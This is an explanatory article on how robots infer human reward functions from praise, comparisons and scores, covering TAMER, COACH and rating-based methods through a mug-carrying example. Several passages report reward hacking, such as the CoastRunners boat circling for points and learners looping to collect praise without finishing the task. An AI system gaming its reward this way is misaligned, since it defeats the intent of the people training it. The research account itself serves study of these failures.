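# Inferring User Intent from Evaluative Feedback in Robot Reward Learning

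## How can a robot work out what a person wants from their judgments?

In reward learning, a robot estimates what a person wants from that person's behaviour, instead of pursuing an objective that an engineer fixed beforehand. The person might demonstrate the task, push the robot's arm, praise the robot, score its performance out of five or choose between two motions. Researchers call praise, scores and choices evaluative feedback because they judge something the robot has already done. Reward learning methods treat all of this behaviour as evidence about a hidden reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action, with higher numbers where the person would be more pleased. The robot can use its estimate of this rule to look for high-scoring motions, even in situations the person never commented on.

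### The mug example and its vocabulary

A robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table with a laptop on it, while someone sits nearby. One user wants the coffee quickly, while another would rather wait than have it pass over the laptop. Researchers have used versions of this scene for about a decade. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) contrasts a good and a bad way of moving a mug. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a simulated user pushes a coffee-carrying arm away from a laptop. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a simulated arm carries a cup past both a laptop and a human.

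At any moment the scene is in some state (the positions of the joints, the mug, the laptop and the person), and the robot takes an action, such as turning its elbow slightly. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one motion, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. The robot picks its actions using a rule called a policy, and it tries to find a policy whose trajectories have the highest return it can achieve. It may do this by planning or by reinforcement learning, which improves the policy through trial and error.

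In the simplest and commonest form, the reward depends on a few features, which are measurable aspects of the motion such as speed or distance from the laptop. Each feature has a weight, a number that says how much the user cares about it:

reward = weights · features = (weight on speed × speed) + (weight on clearance × clearance)

Clearance here means the distance from the laptop or the person, whichever is nearer. Because the reward is a plain sum, the return of a whole trajectory equals the same weights applied to the features totalled along the way. Suppose that the arm can take a straight path or a detour, with the totals rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

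| Motion | Speed | Clearance | Return for a hurried user (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | Return for a careful user (weights 0.2 and 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Detour | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

The two users watch the same motions and rank them in opposite orders. The robot can measure the motions' features itself, but it doesn't know how much weight each user gives them.

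Someone still has to choose the features, and the choice limits what the robot can learn. In their coffee scene, Merker and colleagues use the distance to the laptop, the distance to the human, the height above the table and how upright the cup stays. Without the last feature, no weights could express a dislike of spilled coffee. The list can also get long. The 2016 work on manipulation preferences used 27 numbers for the configuration of the arm alone. The alternative is a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict reward, often directly from images. The designer then doesn't have to list features, but Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that tracking uncertainty over all of a large network's parameters is rarely practical.

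### Why engineers struggle to write the reward by hand

An engineer who sets the reward weights by hand runs a risk, because a learning algorithm finds whatever behaviour scores highest, whether or not the engineer thought of it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which researchers trained a boat in the racing game CoastRunners using the game's score as the reward. The boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but still scored about 20 percent more than human players. Earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend is called reward hacking. A mug-carrying arm rewarded only for clearance could do the same by holding the mug in a far corner and never delivering it.

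Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot policies on the human-written rewards that come with two simulation benchmarks. They recorded how often each policy completed its task, and had a vision-language model (a system that reads images and text) grade how well videos of the behaviour matched a written instruction. On twelve tabletop tasks, the detailed human-written rewards led to 74 percent success and an alignment score of 0.68 out of 1. On four tasks for a simulated humanoid, such as moving a package to a target, success fell to 8 percent and alignment to 0.25. The humanoid figures are a somewhat unfair measure of the rewards, because that benchmark came without written instructions and Lee and colleagues added them afterwards. A low success rate can also mean that the learning algorithm never found the behaviour that a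 sound reward described.

Having a language model write the reward code improved task success more than it improved alignment. With Eureka, an earlier system that works this way, the humanoid completed its tasks far more often but reached an alignment of only 0.47. In one task, it was told to push the package to the target but threw it instead.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) lists redundancy and preference misalignment alongside reward hacking as recurring failures of reward design. A redundant reward counts the same thing twice, as when separate terms for "far from the laptop" and "far from the keyboard" double the weight of a single concern. Preference misalignment means that the terms are reasonable but the balance between them is not the user's. The usual remedy is to train the robot, watch it, adjust the reward and train again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback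 to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this process slow and ad hoc, and notes that it takes reinforcement learning expertise that many people who know the task lack. More rounds of adjustment would not solve the mug problem, because the hurried user and the careful one need different weights and the engineer has met neither.

### Showing, judging, and the manner of doing a task

A person can convey the missing weights by demonstrating the task or by judging the robot's behavior. In a demonstration, the person performs the task or guides the robot through it, perhaps by steering the arm with a joystick or moving it by hand. In evaluative feedback, the person only gives an opinion. This can be praise or scolding, a rating (a score or category for one trajectory on its own), a comparison (a statement of which of two trajectories is better) or a ranking of several. A correction, such as a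 shove that moves the arm away from the laptop, is partly a judgment and partly a demonstration, because the person objects to what the robot is doing and shows it something better.

Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, explain the appeal of giving judgments by comparing the person to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still give useful comments. Demonstrations mislead partly because a robot arm with many joints is hard to steer. Bıyık adds that people have habits and limited attention, and that they do not always want a machine to do what they do themselves. In one driving study he cites, people preferred an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they had driven. Merker and colleagues describe a user who teaches the coffee task while paying little attention to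 how close the cup comes to the human. The robot can then learn a good deal from the demonstrations about the user's preferences regarding the laptop, but almost nothing reliable about those regarding the person.

A comparison gives the robot only one answer after the user has watched two whole motions, while a demonstration contains an action for every moment of the task. Bıyık writes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that such feedback is easier to give but arrives in small increments, so the robot may need many more rounds of it.

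Judgments are particularly useful for working out what style a person wants, meaning the manner in which the robot does a task when several manners reach the same goal. In the mug task, the goal is for the mug to end up, still full, in front of the user. The straight path and the detour both achieve this, so a check for success cannot tell them apart. In Lee and colleagues' package task, an early reward got the box to its target every time but had an alignment score of just 0.30, because the humanoid leaned its torso on the box instead of pushing with its hands. Later revisions of the reward raised the score to 0.68. A reward function that captures what a person wants has to cover both goal and style, and users' disagreements tend to be about style.

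### From an answer back to the reward

The robot infers what a person cares about from the judgments they give. It starts by assuming that some reward function underlies those judgments, which is convenient but not always true. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that a true reward may not exist where people judge by subjective and inconsistent standards, such as taste. Where the assumption approximately holds, the robot also needs a user model, which is an assumption about how a person's feedback depends on what they want. The robot can learn from an answer only by using such a model. For example, "I prefer the detour" would reveal nothing about the reward function's weights if the user had chosen by tossing a coin.

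The standard choice is the noisy-rational model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, state it in general form. The person picks one option from a set, and better options are more probable, with probability proportional to exp(β × return). For a comparison between trajectories A and B this becomes

P(person picks A) = exp(β × return of A) / (exp(β × return of A) + exp(β × return of B))

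The rationality parameter β is how reliably the robot assumes the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person picks at random. For the careful user in the table, the detour is better by 0.38, so this user picks it about 59 percent of the time with β = 1 and about 98 percent with β = 10. For any β above zero, mistakes are more frequent when the two returns are close, as they are in everyday choices.

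As β approaches infinity, the robot treats the person as never making mistakes, so each answer rules out every reward function that scores the rejected motion higher than the chosen one. The robot learns quickly this way, but one careless click would permanently rule out the true reward function. With a moderate β, later answers can outweigh a mistake.

Only the product of β and the return enters the formula, so doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β. A robot therefore cannot distinguish a distracted person with strong preferences from an attentive person with mild ones by their choices alone. Researchers usually limit the scale of the weights to separate its effect from that of β. Merker and colleagues, for example, cap the length of the weight vector at 1.

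Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by assuming that a person settles for an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this assumption, the exponential one has maximum entropy, meaning that using it adds the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin gives a lower β. Psychologists and economists use the same formula, which is called the Bradley-Terry model when there are two options. Alternatives include the Thurstonian model, which adds normally distributed noise to each option's value before the person compares them.

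Bayes' rule then turns the user model around:

P(reward function | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | reward function) × P(reward function)

The last factor is the prior, the probability the robot assigned to each candidate reward function before any feedback. The middle factor comes from the user model and is the probability of the user's answer if that candidate were the true one. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, is the posterior, the robot's probabilities over the candidates after the feedback. When a user picks the detour, candidates that weight clearance heavily gain probability and those that weight speed heavily lose it. No candidate's probability drops to zero, because a user in a hurry might have picked the detour by mistake. Further answers multiply in the same way, provided that each depends only on the question and what the person wants, not on earlier answers.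 With a neural-network reward model, researchers often skip the full posterior and keep only the reward function that best fits the answers.

The scheme also applies to feedback other than comparisons. It treats a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown. Jeon and colleagues treat switching the robot off as a choice between the motion it was about to complete and one that stops where it is. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) expresses ratings, corrections and descriptions in the same form. These types of feedback differ in the set of options the robot assumes the person was choosing from, and a wrong assumption about that set distorts the estimate.

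### The loop

This kind of learning usually proceeds in rounds. The robot shows some behaviour, often as a query, which is a set of trajectories for the person to judge, and the person responds. The robot updates its posterior or its reward model, then replans so that its policy does well under the new estimate. The next round uses the resulting behaviour. Metz and colleagues describe the same cycle for reinforcement learning from human feedback in general, and one of their examples is a household robot that has to learn its new owners' habits.

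The pace of learning from feedback varies a great deal. In the 2017 system from OpenAI and DeepMind, which Dharna and colleagues describe, the learner began by acting at random, and a person occasionally compared two short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. At the other extreme, the robot arm in *Physical Interaction as Communication* learned from corrections while it was moving. After four corrections from the simulated user, it kept the coffee away from the laptop unaided.

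Replanning matters because it produces motions that nobody has judged yet. Suppose the robot has learned from a few answers to stay far from the laptop, but nothing about the person. Its best motion under that estimate may be a wide arc that swings hot coffee past the person's shoulder. If the next query includes the arc, the user can reject it, which raises the weight on distance from the person. This correction happens only if the robot shows the bad motion and the user notices what is wrong with it.

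### A short history

Inverse reinforcement learning, the recovery of a reward function from demonstrations, took shape with work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. In 2008 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, a method for training an agent through a human trainer's praise and criticism. Two methods for learning from comparisons followed in 2017. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had a robot choose its own comparison questions and infer reward weights from the answers, while Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained deep reward models on people's choices between clips. For some years afterwards, each task generally still had its own reward. That changed with foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad data and reuse for many purposes. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods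 that use such models to evaluate robot behaviour, many of them built so that one evaluator can serve many tasks when given an instruction and a video. *Robometer* (2026), one such general-purpose evaluator, still learns partly from judgments of which of two trajectories is better.

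## What does a person mean by praising or scolding a robot?

When a robot asks a person to compare motions, it has a list of the options, but it has no such list when a user says "good" while the arm is carrying the mug around the laptop. The word could be a reward for the robot to earn again, a judgment that the last move was correct, or a comment that the robot is doing better than before. Each interpretation is a different model of the user and leads to a different learning rule. Unlike a score for a whole trajectory, the word also comes mid-motion, so the robot has to infer which moment it refers to.

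### Praise as a reward to collect

The most direct method puts the person's feedback where a reinforcement learning algorithm expects its reward. Let f be the feedback, with +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it makes this update:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (f + γ × V(s′))

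Here s′ is the state the robot reaches, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the best action there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because of the V(s′) term, an action becomes valuable if it leads to states where the user tends to say "good", even if the user never commented on the action itself.

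The same term can also keep a robot from finishing its task. Suppose the mug is one step from the user, who gives +1 for each step towards them and −0.5 for each step away. Delivering the mug earns +1 and ends the task. Stepping back and then forward again, forever, is worth about 2.1 at a discount factor of 0.9, so a robot that maximises this reward never hands over the coffee. Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle because the robot returns to where it started having collected more praise than scolding.

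Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people's feedback contains these cycles. They asked 39 people online to help train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles to walk along a path into a house without entering the garden. Each participant watched 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up each person's feedback around a loop that followed the path most of the way and returned through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people, so a reward-maximising dog would have circled forever.

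These participants never saw a dog exploit their generosity, and a real trainer might stop giving treats once the dog had learned. In a second experiment, 37 people therefore each trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog was scripted to improve until it was perfect on days six and seven, then walk the loop on day eight. The loop's total fell to an average of +0.67 but was still positive for 24 of the 37.

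Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, reanalysed these data and added experiments. One tested whether people use treats as incentives but words as messages. Forty new participants could give only physical responses, from a shock to a biscuit, and another forty could give only verbal ones. The results hardly differed, with 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second producing at least one positive reward cycle.

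Another experiment gave the incentive interpretation some support. With seven perfect days in a row instead of two, the average total around the loop dropped to +0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. So people do taper their praise, although their rewards for correct steps along the path stayed above zero. Ho and colleagues point out that a trainer thinking about incentives could have removed the cycle much sooner by cutting those rewards until even light punishment outweighed them.

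The strongest evidence comes from studies in which the learner responded to the feedback. In three studies with 180 trainers each, participants taught one of six algorithms. Four treated the feedback as a reward to maximise, and two used it to infer which behaviour the trainer wanted. All six learned to stay on the path, but trainers had far more success getting the two inferring algorithms to finish the task. The reward-maximisers tended to wander along the path collecting praise. In simulation, all six algorithms learned the task when the trainer rewarded only entering the house and punished wrong turns. The human trainers did not adopt this strategy, and they did not reduce their praise when a learner exploited that praise. Algorithms that were better at maximising reward were, if anything, harder to train. The pattern held when the learner was a virtual four-year-old boy instead of a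 dog.

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) offer an explanation in *Social is special*, using the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing that way after the mentor stops reading the work. A pure reward-maximiser would gradually drop the habit once the praise stopped, but the student took the praise as information about what good writing is.

### Praise as a verdict on the action

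TAMER, which stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, removes the incentive to loop by removing the look into the future. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, wanted people to be able to pass on what they know about a task without any expertise in programming. TAMER learns to predict the person's feedback H(s, a) for each action and corrects the prediction whenever feedback arrives:

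new H(s, a) = old H(s, a) + α × (f − old H(s, a))

The robot then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It does not add up the praise it might receive later, because TAMER assumes that the person has already considered the consequences. If the user says "good" as the arm turns away from the laptop, they have presumably judged where that turn leads. Because the robot ignores future praise, it gains nothing by stepping back to earn the same praise again. However, Ho and colleagues note that it also loses a useful way of generalising from present feedback to future actions.

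TAMER still records praise as a quantity. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat feedback as a label that directly marks an action as right or wrong. Suppose that the person labels each action correctly with probability C, and that the robot begins with no opinion. If d is the number of "good" labels for an action minus the number of "bad" ones, Bayes' rule gives

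P(action is right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

With C = 0.8, one "good" raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, and one "bad" afterwards brings it back to 0.5. The strength of the praise makes no difference. The trainer's reliability, C, plays a similar role to β in the noisy-rational model, since the robot needs more labels to become confident when the value is lower.

SABL, a related Bayesian method by Robert Loftin and colleagues, also models how often a trainer gives explicit praise or criticism, so the robot can learn from a trainer who says nothing.

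### Praise as a comment on progress

The methods above assume that what a person thinks of an action does not depend on how the robot has been behaving. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put this assumption to the test. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green cells. For two rounds the dog behaved badly (straight through the green), acceptably (around the green, by an unnecessarily long route) or well (around it by the shortest route). In the third round every dog took the long route. The researchers compared the feedback for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50:

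| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People tended to praise the same step when it followed bad behaviour and scold it otherwise. A robot that assumed the feedback depended only on the step would have learned from some groups that the step was good and from others that it was bad.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the robot's usual behaviour:

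A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In this formula, Q(s, a) is the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy from state s onward.

For the careful user from the mug example, the straight path has a return of 0.34 and the detour 0.72. If each path counts as a single action, a robot that takes the straight path nine times out of ten has an expected return of about 0.38, so the detour has an advantage of 0.34 and deserves warm praise. Once the robot takes the detour nine times out of ten, the advantage shrinks to 0.04, and the praise should fade with it. A third path, which passes the laptop at a moderate distance, has a return of 0.55. That is 0.21 better than always taking the straight path but 0.17 worse than always taking the detour, so the user could sensibly praise the third path early in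 training and scold it after the robot has learned the detour.

The experiment supports the general idea better than the formula. If a dog has always taken the long route, taking it again has an advantage of zero, yet the trainers who saw this dog gave the most negative feedback on average, though the difference between them and the group with the good dog was not statistically significant. Perhaps they were scolding the dog for failing to improve. Individual responses also varied widely, with standard deviations above 20 in every group.

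To learn from this kind of feedback, MacGlashan and colleagues developed COACH, or Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one component chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how they compare with expectations. COACH gives the critic's job to the person. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, the update is

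new θ = old θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more probable. Praise moves the policy in that direction, and scolding moves it the other way. COACH can change the robot's behaviour quickly, but it never explicitly estimates the reward function, so the robot ends up with a policy but no description of what the user cares about to apply to a different table.

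The next table shows what happens when a user says "good" after the arm takes the detour. Both paths start out equal, and every rule with a learning rate uses 0.5.

| Method | What the robot updates | Before | After one "good" | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no praise expected later | Value of the detour | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Q-learning, later praise worth 2 | Value of the detour | 0 | 1.40 | 2.10 |
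| TAMER | Predicted feedback for the detour | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Policy shaping, C = 0.8 | Probability that the detour is right | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| COACH | Probability of taking the detour | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Q-learning and TAMER are equivalent exactly when nothing follows the action. They differ once the robot expects more praise later, which is also the condition for a positive reward cycle.

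### Two minutes with a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. It learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones, such as following the ball, but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts.

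Forgetting caused one of those failures. The robot was supposed to travel back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, but after learning what to do at the cylinder, it had forgotten some of what it knew about the ball. The researchers then showed the cause in a simpler case. They taught the robot to stay still near the ball by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects present, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove off.

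TAMER's update rule explains this odd result. If rapid presses have raised the predicted feedback for staying to 5, a later reward of 1 is below the prediction, so the rule lowers the prediction towards 1. Driving forward can then have higher predicted feedback than staying. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more probable.

The comparison is limited because the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used strategies that COACH supports, such as reducing praise as the robot improved. An ordinary user might train differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) has the same limitation. It extended COACH to a neural network that learned from raw images in Minecraft. Two of the researchers trained the network to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room, using fewer than a hundred feedback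 signals and 10 to 15 minutes per task. A neural-network version of TAMER also learned to reach the block reliably within a few attempts, but it kept stopping on patrol.

### Late words and silence

People usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. The TurtleBot makes 6 to 24 decisions in that time, and a robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels 10 to 40 centimetres. If someone says "bad" because the arm moved the mug over the laptop, the robot can wrongly apply the feedback to the safe movement that followed. TAMER divides the feedback among the actions taken in the period the person was probably judging. COACH assigns it to a moment a fixed number of steps earlier (six in the TurtleBot tests) and spreads it further back using an eligibility trace, which is a fading record of recent actions.

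The rate at which credit fades for older actions determines how far back feedback applies. With the setting for +1 and −1, an action's share of the credit halved in about half a second. With the setting for +4, halving took almost four minutes, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence at once. In one test, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and pressed +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it.

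Much of the time the person gives no feedback, and methods handle this silence differently. Q-learning treats it as a reward of zero, which is lower than the reward for praise. A user who stops saying "good" because the robot has mastered the detour therefore slowly teaches it that the detour has lost its value. The original version of TAMER skips the update when there is no feedback (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*). COACH also leaves its policy unchanged during silence, although later feedback can still reinforce or discourage the actions the robot took then.

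SABL lets a robot learn from silence. Suppose a user scolds nine out of ten wrong moves but praises only three out of ten right ones, and so is silent after 10 percent of wrong moves and 70 percent of right ones. Silence is then seven times as likely after a right move as after a wrong one, so a robot that began undecided should now be 87.5 percent sure the move was right. If the user instead praises freely and rarely criticises, silence suggests the move was wrong. The robot has to learn which kind of user it has, and people may change from one kind to the other during a session. In the Minecraft experiments, the trainers gave less feedback as the robot improved. This fits the idea that praise is a comment on progress, but MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that tired trainers would also give less feedback.

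### Where these interpretations fall short

A large minority of people in the dog experiments gave feedback that fits none of the three interpretations. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants in the first experiment by their pattern of responses. One group of 17 rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 17 rewarded any move onto the path, even one that led away from the house. (The later reanalysis, which used a different measure of similarity, put the groups at 15 and 16.) All but 5 of the second 17 mentioned the house when describing the goal, so most of them had understood the task. They seem to have been teaching which places were allowed. In the mug task, the equivalent is a user who says "good" whenever the mug is clear of the laptop, even when the arm is carrying it away from them. A robot that interprets this as "correct move" learns to carry the mug in the wrong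 direction.

It is also uncertain how well the results carry over to robots, because the participants were training cartoon dogs and children on tiny grids, and people may expect different things of a machine. The experiments do not rule out that people sometimes use feedback as an incentive. For a single action with no consequences, an incentive and a message look the same, and Ho and colleagues expect that people often mix the two.

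The best algorithm therefore depends on the trainer. Shah and colleagues compared three algorithms in a simulated grid world, with feedback that followed a fixed formula. TAMER did well when the feedback marked each action as right or wrong, did poorly when it was the immediate reward of each step, and had difficulty when it was the advantage. Q-learning and a modified COACH handled all three types of feedback. The modification gives less weight to later steps, in line with the discount factor. Shah and colleagues show that COACH can settle on a suboptimal policy without this change.

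Shah and colleagues also argue that Q-learning will find the intended behaviour if the trainer gives 1 for every right action and 0 for every wrong one, since any mistake forfeits a point. Their argument assumes an endless series of steps, but the mug task ends on delivery, so the robot can again earn more by shuttling back and forth than by delivering the mug. At a discount factor of 0.9, four correct steps to the user earn 3.4 points, while shuttling endlessly and earning a point on every second step earns 5.3.

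One remedy is to use live feedback as a supplement to a task reward instead of a replacement for it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews twelve families of methods that adjust rewards during training, and interactive shaping by people is one of them. The classical safeguard for such supplements is to give every state a fixed score, called a potential, and to pay the robot only for changes in it:

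bonus = γ × potential of the new state − potential of the old state

Without discounting, these bonuses cancel out around any loop, because the robot loses whatever it gained by approaching the user when it backs away. The bonus can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The people in the dog experiments did not give feedback of this form, since their praise for going forward outweighed their punishment for going back. Bahrpeyma adds that the classical guarantee covers only potentials that stay fixed, whereas in current systems the feedback changes while the robot learns. Researchers do not yet know how quickly the reward can change before learning becomes unstable.

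## How does a robot learn from scores?

A user who scores a finished motion doesn't need good timing, because they watch the arm deliver the mug before giving a number. The robot no longer has to guess which moment they meant, but it has to work out from a single number which aspects of a motion made up of hundreds of actions earned that score.

### Treating the score as a measurement

The simplest method assumes that the score is the return plus some random error. El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

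score = weights · features totalled along the trajectory + noise

A robot can learn from scores by choosing the reward-function weights that minimize the squared differences between the actual and predicted scores, which is ordinary least-squares regression. The noise in the person's scores must average to zero, so the person may be erratic but not consistently harsh. The trajectories can come from anywhere, including old logs. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, 2016) describes learning from scores as changing the expert's role from demonstrator to judge.

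Suppose that the careful user from the mug example gives the straight path 3.4 out of 10 and the detour 7.2. The robot then has two equations:

0.9 × (weight on speed) + 0.2 × (weight on clearance) = 3.4

0.4 × (weight on speed) + 0.8 × (weight on clearance) = 7.2

The solution is 2 for speed and 8 for clearance, the same 1:4 ratio as the user's true weights. If the scores are noisy, the robot needs more data. El Asri and colleagues prove that the squared error in the learned reward is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of scored trajectories.

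They also compared scores with demonstrations in small simulated problems, using noisy scores rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 10. With 500 trajectories, they tested regression on the scores against two algorithms that ignored the scores and treated the trajectories as demonstrations. To do as well as regression, one algorithm needed the trajectories to be optimal in about 55 percent of states, and the other in about 80 percent.

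The simulated scores fitted the regression's assumptions by design, but a real person's may not. Suppose a second user has the same preferences but scores every motion two points lower, giving 1.4 and 5.2. The solution is now about 0.13 for speed and 6.4 for clearance, a ratio of roughly 1:50, which wrongly implies that this user hardly cares about speed. Adding a constant to the equation would fix this error, given a third scored motion, but it would not help if a user treats the step from 8 to 9 as much larger than the step from 5 to 6. El Asri and colleagues avoided relying on the exact numbers when they applied their method to a spoken system for booking appointments. They first fitted the callers' ratings, from 1 to 10, with a model that uses only the ratings' order, and then ran the regression on that model's scores.

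### Drawing a curve instead of giving a number

People can also score every moment of a motion. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019), people used a technique called reward sketching. They moved through a video of a robot arm while drawing a curve between 0 and 1 to show the arm's progress towards a goal. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

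The annotators largely agreed on which moments in a video were better than others, but they often disagreed about how high the curve should be. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained their reward model on how the frames ranked instead of on the curve's heights. If the curve was more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another in the same video, the model had to predict a reward at least 0.1 higher for that frame. A second rule kept the predicted reward above 0.9 for frames that the annotator had marked as successful and below 0.7 for the rest.

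For the task of stacking a green block on a red one, people sketched rewards for 1,201 episodes, and the reward model then labelled all of the roughly 38,000 episodes in the dataset. A policy trained on this data stacked the blocks in 60 percent of trials on a real robot, and a similar policy for lifting a block succeeded in 80 percent. Early reward models gave high rewards to some unwanted behaviours, and the policies exploited these errors. Annotators had to sketch rewards for those episodes too, usually over two or three rounds of training.

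Cabi and colleagues acknowledge that sketching is a poor fit for tasks where varying the speed matters or where the motion repeats, as in walking. Sketching would also fail to capture much of what the mug's users disagree about, because a progress curve rises as the mug approaches the user, whichever path the arm takes. The curve therefore conveys the goal better than the style of movement.

### Scores as ordered categories

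A robot can respect the order of a person's scores without assuming that the steps between them are equal. The standard statistical tool for this is the ordered logit model, which Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use for the ratings in a system that combines several types of feedback. In this model, the person perceives the return of a motion with some random error and compares it with a set of personal thresholds called cutpoints. With three categories, the person says "bad" if the perceived return is below the first cutpoint, "good" if it is above the second, and "neutral" if it is in between. The probability of each category is

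P(category) = F(upper cutpoint − return) − F(lower cutpoint − return)

where F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The lowest category has a lower cutpoint of minus infinity, and the highest has an upper cutpoint of plus infinity. Here is how three people would rate the same motion, with a return of 0.5:

| Rater | Cutpoints | Bad | Neutral | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | −1 and 1 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
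| Stricter | 0 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Rarely says "good" | −1 and 3 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.08 |

The third rater's cutpoints are further apart, so "neutral" covers a wide range of quality. Regression on the numbers 1, 2 and 3 would treat all three people's categories as equally spaced.

Raising both cutpoints by 1 has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering the return by 1, so the robot cannot tell from a single "bad" whether the motion was poor or the rater was strict. After many ratings from one person, the robot can learn from the differences between motions, because the same cutpoints apply to all of them. If it pools ratings from several people and assumes that they share cutpoints, it can mistake a rater's strictness for a preference about motions. For example, if a strict rater scores mostly detours and a lenient one mostly straight paths, the robot may conclude that people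 dislike detours.

### Rating-based reinforcement learning

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, bring ordered categories to neural-network reward models. The user watches one short clip at a time and picks a class. The reward model predicts a return for each clip, and the method rescales these returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Each class covers a range of returns between two boundaries, and the probability that the user picks it is

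P(class) ∝ exp(−k × (return − lower boundary) × (return − upper boundary))

When a clip's return falls inside a class's range, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive and the class is likely. Outside the range, the exponent is negative and the class is less likely. The constant k works much like β and is higher for a more consistent rater. With five equal classes and k = 30, a clip with a return of 0.5 has a 62 percent chance of being rated in the middle class and a 19 percent chance for each class next to it. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the user's actual ratings.

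The method sets the boundaries according to how often each person gives each rating. If a user rates five clips out of ten bad, three neutral and two good, the method sorts the clips by predicted return, from lowest to highest, then puts one boundary halfway between the fifth and sixth clips and the other halfway between the eighth and ninth. If a harsher user rates eight clips bad, the first boundary moves up to the gap between the eighth and ninth.

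Wu, White and colleagues (2025) object in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* that training of this kind ignores the order of the classes, although a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. The objection is less convincing for this classifier than for ordinary ones, because its classes lie along a single scale of returns. If a user rates a clip "good", the second-highest of five classes, and the predicted return is in the middle of the "very good" range, the model gives the user's rating a probability of 23 percent. If the predicted return is in the middle of the "bad" range, the probability is 0.5 percent, so training penalises this error much more. Wu and colleagues nevertheless got better results with simulated raters by adding a regression term.

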